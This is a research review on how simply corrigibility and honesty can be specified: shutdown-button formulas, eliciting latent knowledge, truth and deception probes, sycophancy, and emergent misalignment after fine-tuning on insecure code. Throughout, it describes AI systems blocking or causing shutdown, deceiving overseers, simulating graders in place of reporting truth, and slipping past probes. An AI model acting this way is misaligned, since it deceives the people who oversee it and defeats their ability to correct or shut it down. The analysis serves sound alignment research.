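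Harms considered dropping the second term. Obedience would then score 1 in this example, and the ruinous system would score 0. But when an order was unclear, the system might do whatever suited most possible values, which could include gathering power until the order became clear.

He also considered changing the second term so that the person's words there have nothing to do with their real values. Obedience then wins by 0.5 to 0.25, but subtracting the second term still rewards outcomes for being bad by other values. Suppose the system could produce an outcome worth 0.9 by the values the person expresses and −1 by the other values. The second term averages these to −0.05, so the outcome scores 0.9 − (−0.05) = 0.95. The person's favourite outcome scores only 0.5, so the system would give people slightly less than they asked for because the result is terrible by values they don't hold.

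Harms discarded the formula but still thinks corrigibility is the best target. This seems reasonable, because a bad formula for an idea doesn't show that the idea is complicated. But the formula's failure weakens the evidence that the idea is simple, since people's shared intuition about corrigibility wasn't enough for them to see that the formula was catastrophic.

### Giving up a preference

Other researchers have tried to define only part of corrigibility. The philosopher Thornley states the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's theorems show that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they must give something up to do so. One condition is that, given any two options, the agent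 either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Thornley proposes training agents that violate this condition. Such an agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. It prefers ten coins to four if both trajectories last a week, but has no preference between any one-week trajectory and any two-week trajectory. This differs from indifference, because adding a coin to one trajectory wouldn't make the agent prefer it. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probability of each length.

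For example, suppose the agent can leave the button alone or spend one coin on blocking it:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Coins if the run is short | Coins if the run is long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Block the button | 1% | 3 | 9 | 8.94 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the button because that gives the higher average. Thornley's agent ignores the first column. Blocking would leave it with one coin fewer whether the run is short or long, so it leaves the button alone.

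Researchers tested a training method for this in small gridworlds where an agent collected coins and could press a button to delay its shutdown. Its reward shrank if it kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to collect coins effectively at each length and to choose between lengths nearly at random. This shows that the method can work, although such simple agents couldn't have deceived anyone.

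Thornley's rule can be stated in one sentence, without reference to people. But it covers only shutdown, so an agent could satisfy it and still lie to its principal about everything else. A version of the coin problem may also return. Suppose heads is worth 10 only if the run continues, and short runs are worth nothing. An arm that shuts the agent down on tails raises the average value of long runs from 5 to 10 and leaves short runs at 0. An agent that evaluates each length separately would therefore want the arm, unless it reasoned differently about cause and evidence.

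### Five values in order

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), uses a short list of values and makes the earlier ones outweigh the later ones. The weights here are an example that meets Nayebi's conditions when the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest impact penalty that matters is 0.1:

| Value | What the system gets points for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
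| Deference | Waiting for approval, not acting alone or switching itself off | 34 |
| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as if it had done nothing | 23 |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements about its situation | 22 |
| Low impact | Keeping its effect on a set of auxiliary goals small | 21 |
| Task | Doing its job | 1 |

Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting without approval scores −1, so acting without approval scores 68 points less than waiting. Truthfulness can make up at most 44 of those points, low impact 21 and the task 2. These total only 67, so the system always waits.

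Nayebi proves that in a game with a single decision, the best policy for such a system is to ask for approval, keep the switch working, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects. This holds even if the person and the system have different information. If the person also stops every action they expect to be harmful, and shutting down immediately wouldn't be harmful, the system does no harm on average.

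The system asks before every action, which would make a fast software agent much less useful. The person also has to decide based on what the system tells them, and true statements can mislead. Nayebi relies on the low-impact value to block misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, so this protection depends on the choice of auxiliary goals.

The theorem for many decisions allows for small errors in learning the values and in planning. It requires any successor that the system builds to inherit the same five values, so it doesn't explain why the system would choose such successors by itself. It also assumes that certain safety margins, which come from the gaps between the weights, are larger than

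2Wγ / (1 − γ)

where W is the sum of the weights (with the task's weight multiplied by its largest value) and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. The margin for low impact can't exceed that value's own weight. Three other weights are larger, so this margin is less than a quarter of W, and the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9.

An agent that made one decision a day would then give the seventh day less than 1/500,000 as much weight as the first. The limit on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each additional step. These are sufficient conditions, and a real system could do much better. But the theorem provides little information about systems that plan far ahead, which have the most to gain from avoiding shutdown.

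Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system, such as one that an attacker has modified, will ever become incorrigible. Checking whether it does so within a limited number of steps is feasible.

If each of the five values takes ten concepts, the whole list takes about 850 bits, compared with the earlier estimate of 27,000 bits for human values. Corrigibility may therefore be fairly simple even if it has no single core. The 850-bit estimate holds only if the system already has robust concepts for the switch, the truth and the auxiliary goals.

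### Goals that serve other goals

Wentworth hopes that corrigibility has a single core. He starts from the part of the aliens test in which one AI builds another, and expects the parent to design the child so that the two act as one optimiser for the parent's goal. The rules that let them work together should include some corrigible behaviour, such as the child reporting what it learns and stopping when the parent's plan changes. If a person takes the parent's place, the alignment target is for the person and the AI to act as a single optimiser of the person's values.

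One reader doubted that corrigibility is an easier target than human values. To follow an order as intended, the reader argued, a system has to understand many unstated limits, such as not taking the order too far. The reader asked why we wouldn't just order a system that understands all that to build a utopia. Wentworth says a conversation with Yudkowsky convinced him that the two targets share a problem. People value being able to correct their AI systems, so anyone who wants to express human values mathematically has to express corrigibility too. This suggests that corrigibility is at most as hard to express as human values, and that work on it is useful for either target.

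In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell described a more specific candidate for the core, based on instrumental goals, which are goals that serve other goals. Suppose someone planning a wedding wants a marquee. They won't spend the food budget on it, they will tell the caterers where it is going, and they will forget about it if the wedding moves indoors. Someone who wanted marquees for their own sake would do none of this. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system might be corrigible if it treated all its goals as instrumental, perhaps without any final goal.

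Building a system with instrumental goals but no final goal is the most direct answer to the claim that corrigibility is anti-natural, because every capable planner already has instrumental goals and drops them when plans change. But the final goal usually settles conflicts between instrumental goals. If a couple planning a wedding can afford either a marquee or a band, they can ask which would make the wedding better. A system without a final goal would have to ask its principal or guess what they would choose, so it would still need a pointer to the principal. Pursuing an instrumental goal also requires care only for the rest of the same plan, so the couple may be happy to take the last marquee from another wedding. The idea is promising, but it needs a formal definition before anyone can test it as severely as utility indifference has been tested.

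### Would a near miss correct itself?

Designers might not need an exact definition of corrigibility if small mistakes tend to shrink. Christiano argues that a system with a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences will normally want its successors to have the same distortion. A corrigible system will instead want successors that share the overseer's real preferences, because it knows the overseer would want the distortion corrected. A range of roughly corrigible systems would then converge, like balls rolling to the bottom of a basin. If this is right, designers only have to describe corrigibility well enough to produce a roughly corrigible system, and later corrections can supply the rest.

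Corrigibility may not be the only target with a basin of attraction. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* is about whether human values have one too. Wentworth once presumed that they did, since people want AI to be correctable, and a system that roughly shared their values would also want this.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) compares the process to building a cargo ship and testing it only on a lake. The builders can fix every leak they find, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Fixing leaks doesn't show them how strong the hull should be, so they also need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

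For example, suppose a system starts with 100 flaws, and tests can reveal 90 of them. If each round of corrections removes half of the flaws that tests can still reveal, about three of those 90 remain after five rounds. The system looks 97% better in tests, but it still has the ten flaws that tests can't reveal.

One of Gillen's examples of a hidden flaw is a person who behaves well by imagining what a mentor would say, which works only until they know more than the mentor. A similar AI system would pass every test while it was weaker than its overseers. Asking the system to look for such flaws helps only a little, because it too would be guessing about circumstances it hasn't met. Training against bad behaviour can also remove the visible evidence but leave the cause in place.

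One reader suggested that the system could warn people as it began to change. People often notice a bad habit long before they break it, and those who lose their religion often do so in stages, which gives an attentive pastor time to step in. Gillen accepts that some changes would be gradual, such as a system's growing awareness of how little its overseer knows. But he expects most to happen quickly once the system thinks about the question, and he considers this path to advanced AI almost certain to fail.

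Harms relied on the basin metaphor in 2024, while warning that anti-naturalness might push systems the other way. After talking to Gillen and Wentworth, he conceded that the metaphor obscures how two systems can behave almost equally corrigibly and still have very different internal designs. The last improvement might require a new architecture, and a change that large could take the system out of the basin. He also now expects useful feedback to disappear early unless designers have a much better theory of minds.

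Harms still thinks that a near miss at corrigibility is more likely to be recoverable than a near miss at human values. That seems right for mistakes people can see, because a system that mostly accepts correction will probably let people fix them. Gillen's argument concerns mistakes they can't see, and a basin doesn't help with those until they become visible. That may be too late, depending on how suddenly it happens and how powerful the system is by then. So the basin lets designers specify corrigibility less precisely, but they still have to get right whatever keeps it stable as the system becomes more capable.

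### No core, or few people looking?

MIRI's workshops on the shutdown problem included mathematicians of various kinds, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but nobody found a really good solution. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* treats this as a warning. It argues that if minds that accept correction had a natural form, a simple version should appear in toy models, but every toy model had problems. It also says that the search has not been exhaustive, and that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory.

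Harms's experience also suggests that few people have looked carefully. His formula was public for 17 months before he announced the flaw, although the example that reveals it needs only two sets of values and three outcomes. None of the researchers who read his work seem to have noticed the flaw, and as far as he knows, nobody else at MIRI checked the formula seriously. In an October 2025 interview with Wilbin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal.

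In MIRI's account, the repairs also failed in similar ways, each leaving the system with a reason to interfere with the button. Combining the two utility functions gave it a reason to cause or prevent a press, and rescaling them to be equally attractive worked only until the system's prospects changed. Another repair turned out to be equivalent to having the system believe that nobody could ever press the button. One reader of the account thought of a solution within seconds and couldn't find a fault in it, then discovered that it closely resembled Armstrong's utility indifference. Because people's repairs keep failing in such similar ways, the problem probably contains a real obstacle.

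But that obstacle may come from assuming that the system maximises expected utility. Nearly all the early attempts were searches for a utility function that would make such a system corrigible. Wentworth calls the failures unimpressive, a few hacks that didn't work, and thinks they mostly show that a utility maximiser is the wrong type of object for a corrigible system. Neither Thornley's agents, which lack some preferences, nor systems with only instrumental goals fully fit that assumption. MIRI's defenders can reply that a maximiser is the best available model of a very capable agent, so anyone who proposes a different kind of system has to explain why it wouldn't turn into a maximiser.

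The attempts so far are therefore fairly good evidence against a short formula that simply combines an ordinary goal with a shutdown goal, but much weaker evidence against other kinds of short description. None of them has produced a robust definition of manipulation, and if corrigibility does need a long description, that seems the most likely reason.

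## Is honesty simpler than telling people what they believe?

Honesty is part of most accounts of corrigibility, because people can only correct mistakes they find out about. It could also be a target by itself. People could ask an honest system what its plans would do and reject the bad ones, without first defining low impact. "Say what you believe" uses about three concepts, so it takes about 51 bits to describe to a system that already has them. But "say what the listener believes" is about as short, and someone who grades answers by their own beliefs can't tell the two apart.

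### Truth, honesty and deception

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if the system itself considers it the most likely answer. If Y is what the question is about and P_A stands for the system's own probabilities, the answer y is honest when

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible answer ŷ

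No system knows everything, so none can always be truthful, but even an ignorant system can be honest. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough system's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones if it has enough information to work them out.

The definition is short but leaves out uncertainty. If a system gives a bridge a 51% chance of holding, its honest answer to "Will it hold?" is "yes". Asking for the probability instead fixes this and adds only a concept or two.

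An honest system can still deceive people. Suppose Dan asks whether there is any cake, and his assistant replies that it threw out yesterday's. This is true, but the assistant knows there is another cake in the cupboard. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition by Ward and others that covers such cases. A system S deceives a person T about a statement φ if:

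1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour here. T believes φ if T acts as though they had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had they observed that it was false. S intends an outcome if S would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed whatever S did.

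In one of their games, a defender, who is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, can hold its position or retreat. An enemy sees this choice but not the defender's strength, and wants to attack only if the defender is weak. A weak defender gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for avoiding an attack. The enemy attacks anyone who retreats, so a weak defender holds its position and gets 2 points. This deceives the enemy without a word being said, because the enemy acts as if the defender is strong, while the defender knows it is weak and would have retreated if the enemy were certain not to attack.

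A shorter rule would be to give S no reason to influence T. Sahbane and colleagues tried this by removing the effect of S's choice on T's decision during training. This prevented deception in the war game, but S learned nothing in a second game, where it could earn points only by influencing T's guess about a number, usually towards the right answer but sometimes towards a wrong one. When they instead checked each new policy against the three conditions, S learned the best honest policy in both games. The longer definition therefore worked better, but the check had to cover every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games.

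### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show under a possible plan, and the system carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. The forecast would still look perfect, but the predictor must in some form contain information about the screen, or it couldn't forecast the picture.

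The designers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score on these cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human concepts. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the video. Their answers differ only when people would be wrong, which is when the designers most need a correct answer.

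Better training data can rule out some simulators. For example, one person could rig the camera in a way that other people miss, then label the case correctly. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get this case wrong, but one that simulates an extremely careful viewer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would get it right. The second reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands.

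Friedl and colleagues prove two general results. If the people who grade the answers make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that gets the best possible grades is a simulator of the graders. If the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable systems may still produce the simulator. The second result follows almost directly from its assumptions, since nothing in the method favours the honest system. It does show that designers need something else to make training favour honesty, and simplicity is an obvious candidate.

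Simplicity might not favor honesty much. *What Values May an AI Learn?* considers a chatbot that learns from human ratings. To predict how users will reply, the chatbot needs to represent both what is true and what the user believes, and it probably already compares its text with each. If so, "match what is true" and "match what the user believes" are about equally simple for it. The second also predicts ratings better.

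Suppose honesty takes one fewer concept to describe than telling people what they believe, which gives it a 17-bit advantage, and that it predicts each label with 99% confidence. Each time a grader makes a mistake that the other rule predicts with certainty, honesty loses log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, so three such mistakes cancel its advantage. This assumes a learner that starts from a plain simplicity prior. *What Values May an AI Learn?* notes that current language models instead start out by imitating human reasoning, which probably makes them nicer.

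### Which reporter is shorter?

Christiano and colleagues first suggest penalising complexity. A simulator has to include a whole model of how a person thinks, while a translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the simulator's length depends only on the human model, and the translator may get longer as the predictor grows.

For a rough estimate, suppose a person's model of the world has 100,000 concepts, each depending on ten others. Each of those connections takes 17 bits to name the other concept and 10 bits to give the connection's strength, so the simulator needs 270 bits per concept, or 27 million in total. If the predictor has a billion variables, naming one takes 30 bits.

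| Predictor variables in each human concept | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 million bits | 27 million bits |
| 9 | 27 million bits | 27 million bits |
| 1,000 | 3 billion bits | 27 million bits |

Training a separate reporter for each kind of question makes the translator shorter relative to the simulator. A translator that only answers questions about diamonds needs just a few concepts, while the simulator still needs most of its model of a person. The translator would then be shorter unless "diamond" took about 900,000 variables to specify. Christiano and colleagues answer that, for a large enough predictor, specifying a concept could take more than any such limit. Their example is a predictor that represents the world in terms of low-level physics and a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room.

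Both descriptions in this comparison may be longer than necessary. A translator can use a million variables without listing them. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor with one variable for each point in space, and a translator that finds the diamond by looping over the points, which takes a few lines of code. The simulator could be short too, because a predictor that forecasts what people do probably already contains a model of what they believe, and the simulator would only need to point to that model. Given the predictor, both reporters might take a few hundred bits, and it is hard to say which would be shorter.

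Penalising computation time has a similar problem. A translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, while a simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion itself. But a translator that loops over 10¹³ variables takes nearly three hours at a billion a second, however short its code. It would be faster than the simulator if the training questions required very hard reasoning from the simulator. Questions that are too hard for both, such as what an encrypted message says, don't help. Christiano and colleagues found the time penalty more promising than the complexity penalty and left open whether a clever set of questions could make it work.

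They considered several other penalties and found a counterexample to each:

- **Penalise reporters that wait for the predictor to finish the video.** A translator can stop once it knows what happened to the diamond. But suppose a robber disables the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. The reporter can then work out what people will believe before it can work out what is true.
- **Penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors.** A translator fits only one predictor, while a simulator needs only the video. But a simulator could check that it is attached to the right predictor and give nonsense answers otherwise.
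- **Penalise answers that look inconsistent across similar cases.** A simulator could learn to give whatever answers pass the consistency checks.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to detect a simulator by testing whether it helps with other predictions about people. A scrambled simulator could be unhelpful for those predictions and still answer questions about the vault as a person would.

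These counterexamples show that the penalties could fail, not that they usually would. Christiano and colleagues were looking for methods that work in the worst case, and Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%. The reporter that training finds also depends on which functions neural networks learn most easily.

### A short test for knowledge

Instead of training a reporter on human labels, designers could look for something inside the model that behaves like knowledge. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they give the model one text that answers "yes" (x⁺) and another that answers "no" (x⁻). A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, then assigns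 each text a probability p of being true. They train the probe to minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term rewards confidence.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, this method answered 71.2% correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%. The most encouraging result came when Burns and colleagues tried to mislead one model by showing it wrong answers first. The model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They argued that few features other than truth were likely to pass a test like this.

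*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every yes-or-no feature of the questions gets a perfect score of 0 on the formula. Let h(q) be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The first term becomes [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. With 1,000 questions, there are 2^1000 such functions, and they all get the same score as the truth.

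The proof doesn't show that a real probe would find the wrong features, because a simple probe can't express all of them and training favours some over others. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested real probes on film reviews, adding the word "Banana" to half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The method's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another test, the researchers added the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. The researchers caution that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.

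A subtler test used only examples of Alice's behaviour. She classified texts by topic and answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies and did well on everything else. Other methods were less affected.

The formula states a property of knowledge, so it seems to describe knowledge, but a coherent person's beliefs and the presence of a banana also have that property. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method removes the most obvious difference between the two texts, the words "yes" and "no", and that the next most obvious difference needn't be knowledge. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", since swapping the ends leaves the score unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity in explanations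 of Dan's behaviour, which fit equally well when both the goal and the planner are reversed.

If only a few features in a model looked like truth, designers could list them and choose. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because it helps a language model to represent the beliefs of different cultures, political groups and famous people. But even picking one out of a million takes only 20 bits, and by the earlier estimate, 40 questions with known answers would probably be enough. However, more labels can't rule out the opinion of the best-informed human experts, because it agrees with the truth on every question that people can label.

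### Is truth a direction?

The search would be easier if models stored truth in a simple form. A language model represents each statement as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported directions in this space that separate true statements from false ones, even in sets of statements that weren't used to find the directions.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes with a classifier that uses only the wording. Both were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller. The wording classifier got every answer wrong, presumably because the pairs that make one kind of statement true make the other false. The probe for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters got 7% right, so it mostly made the same mistake. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter version got 55% right, which is far better than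 the wording classifier, though about what guessing would achieve.

Bürger and colleagues explained some failures of this kind in 2024. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Suppose the general part has length 1 and the other part, perpendicular to it, has length 1.5. A true affirmative statement scores 1² + 1.5² = 3.25 on the mixed direction. For a true negated statement, the second part reverses, so the score is 1² − 1.5² = −1.25 and the probe classifies the statement as false. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two directions.

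Truth may therefore need two dimensions rather than one, which is still very simple. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how widely this holds in Llama 3.3 70B, using five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction and ethics. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and worked well on the other four.

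The truth probes failed on sycophantic lies, scoring only about 0.55. The researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again after a user had claimed expertise and suggested an answer. They counted the new answer as a lie if the model had changed it to agree with the user. Of their tests, this is the closest to a system that says what people believe.

A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, including sycophantic lies. The model therefore contains a general truth direction, but finding it required examples of sycophancy. Researchers could build those examples by comparing the model's answers with and without the user's opinion. That comparison wouldn't work for a system that had learned to give the expected answer even when nobody stated an opinion.

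Ying and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. In a 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before this training and 0.62 after it. So this training may make a model's sycophancy harder to detect with an ordinary truth probe.

### Sixteen kinds of deception

An intention to deceive is harder to detect with one probe. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect scores when a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) is tested on the other two. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the probe may have learned to recognise the template of the lies.

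Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used a more varied set of tests. They trained probes on the difference between a model told to be honest and the same model told to be deceptive, then tested them on ten sets of the model's own responses. Some of the training instructions described one of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or telling part of the truth. For the model Gemma 2 9B, the average scores were:

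| Probe | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | 0.721 |
| Best type of probe for each test | 0.797 |

On one test, where the model faced pressure to contradict facts it knew, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing. A probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

The last row of the table is optimistic because the researchers chose the best probe for each test after seeing the results. Their experiments with artificial data suggest that similar gains are possible when the type of deception is known in advance. Naming one type out of 16 takes 4 bits, so deception could be varied and still have a short description. But in practice, someone has to know which type to look for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also found that truth probes fitted to obedient contexts didn't consistently rank a model's actual lies.

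Finding a direction doesn't necessarily let designers control it, either. Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller Llama model along various truth directions while it answered factual questions. Most of the directions specific to one kind of truth made it slightly more confident in correct answers, but the general direction made it slightly less confident. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise found that being able to detect deception doesn't guarantee being able to control it. A short pointer to truth may therefore be good enough for monitoring a system even if it can't be used to make the system honest.

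### Broccoli, bluffs and silence

Most of these definitions and probes concern statements, but people also expect honest advisers to mention things nobody asked about. A system can't mention everything, since reciting a billion variables at one a second would take 32 years. "Tell people what they would want to know" is short, but it depends on what people want, so it has the same problems as every other target defined that way.

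Designers could avoid needing a rule about what the reporter should volunteer by always asking it a few fixed questions. For example, "Is the camera showing what is really in the room?" covers fakes, screens and tricks that nobody has thought of. Christiano and colleagues think that answers to mundane, unambiguous questions like this may be enough to decide which plans are acceptable. People would still have to choose the right questions.

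The three-part definition of deception is short, but it doesn't match what people ordinarily mean when it is applied to misleading truths. Suppose Dan wrongly believes that broccoli cures colds. His assistant suggests broccoli for dinner because it is healthy, and he agrees because he has a cold. By the definition, the assistant deceived him, because it intentionally caused his decision, he acted on a false belief, and the assistant doesn't share that belief. Most people would say it merely failed to correct him, and some would say it did nothing wrong.

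The definition also correctly counts a bluff in poker as deception, but people accept bluffing as part of the game. Ying and colleagues had to make a similar choice in a test where they asked a model to pretend to be dishonest. They counted its true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that perfectly detected literal truth would score 0 on that test. Whether that is a failure depends on whether honesty means saying what is true or doing what the listener expects.

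Rules that follow human norms would therefore be longer, but perhaps not by much. If each of the 16 types of deception needed its own ten-concept rule, the rules would take about 2,700 bits, a tenth of the earlier estimate for describing human values as weighted concepts. Designers could also choose a stricter standard than people use. An assistant that never bluffs and always corrects Dan about broccoli would be tiresome, but its rule would be shorter and leave fewer exceptions to exploit.

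Unclear beliefs are a harder problem because no list of exceptions would settle them. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of what a model knows, and rely on cases where the answer seems obvious. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system use the same variables, so every question refers to something the system has beliefs about. They ask what answering honestly would mean without that assumption. If nothing in the predictor corresponds to "diamond", the predictor has no belief about the diamond to translate, and a reporter that answers anyway can only guess what a person would say.

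## Which targets do trained models pick up easily?

If "say what is true" and "say what the grader believes" both fit the training data, the training process determines which one a model learns. A learner with a simplicity prior would favour the shorter rule. Neural networks are also biased towards simple rules, but a rule that is simple for a network doesn't always have a short program.

### What random networks compute

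Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, filled small neural networks with random numbers and looked at what they computed. Each network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no output, so its behaviour was a column of 128 answers, one for each combination of inputs. There are 2^128 possible columns, and a fair draw would give each of them a chance of about 3 × 10^−39. Random networks are nothing like a fair draw. By the formula that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted to their samples, the commonest function turns up about once in every 89 networks, and the common functions all have simple patterns. The results fit a bound from algorithmic information theory:

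P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the chance that a random network computes the function f, K̃(f) is an estimate of f's description length, and a and b don't depend on f. The formula has the same form as the simplicity prior.

That could be a coincidence, and some other property of networks could explain why they generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by weakening the bias. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 answers until they made no mistakes, then checked the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one of these at random would do no better than chance on the rest. Ordinary networks did much better than chance when the true function was simple. Networks that started from more widely spread random weights had a weaker bias and did significantly worse on the same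 simple functions.

Even the weakened networks produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as the average function. This wasn't enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. The number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a prior has to halve the probability of each function with each bit just to keep the complex ones from dominating. In ordinary networks the two effects almost exactly cancel, so the training data can determine whether the network learns a simple function or a complex one.

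### Simple for a network, short as a program

Valle Pérez and colleagues mostly estimated description length with a measure related to file compression, which looks for repeated patterns. Suppose a function has 20 yes-or-no inputs, and the roughly one million answers in its column are the binary digits of pi. A few lines of code could print the whole column, but the digits look random, so the estimated description length would be high. If the bound holds with this estimate, a random network will practically never compute the function. So a target could have a very short program and still be one that a network is very unlikely to reach.

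The bias towards simplicity can also favour the wrong target. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems tend to rely on superficial features that work in training and fail elsewhere. If the intended target is complicated, a strong preference for simplicity makes a shortcut more likely. This gives a reason to doubt that simplicity will favour honesty over a good imitation of it.

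A language model trained on much of the internet already has a huge stock of concepts before anyone teaches it to behave, so the relevant measure is conditional description length, the length of a target's description given what the model already knows. Defining a concept like "villain" from scratch would take an enormous program, but a language model may need very little extra information to pick it out. In the 2023 preprint of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard and colleagues also caution that systems such as GPT-4 probably owe much of their success to biases other than simplicity.

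### Bad code and praise for dictators

The most striking evidence about what language models pick up easily came by accident. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Models trained this way begin to praise dictators and recommend crimes when people ask about subjects unrelated to code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). This effect, called emergent misalignment, appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. It largely disappeared when the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course.

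Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result at OpenAI without code, by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice. The effect also appeared when they replaced example answers with reinforcement learning, in which a grader gave higher scores to wrong answers. A score carries far less information than a full written answer. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

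Measured rates of misalignment vary a lot with the test. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 27% for a model trained on bad medical advice, 35% for finance and 27% for extreme sports, over 168 questions from outside the training topics. But *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the test prompts shifts the measured rate substantially. The contrast with the security course is even less certain. Nadaf repeated it on a model with 14 billion parameters and got misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version, the opposite of the original result. It is well established that narrow training can have broad effects, but less clear how much the apparent intent behind the examples matters.

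### Why "bad" is shorter than "bad at medicine"

Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. One of them, which they call a "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment more strongly than any other. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed those answers.

The rule "Be toxic" can be specified by naming one feature out of 2.1 million, which takes 21 bits. "Be toxic, but only about medicine" needs at least one more feature, so it takes 42 bits or more. If the training examples are all about medicine, they fit both rules, and a learner with a simplicity prior would favour the broad one by a factor of at least two million. This is only a rough model, since real training adjusts billions of numbers rather than picking features from a list. It predicts that a broadly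 bad character should be easier to learn than a narrow bad habit.

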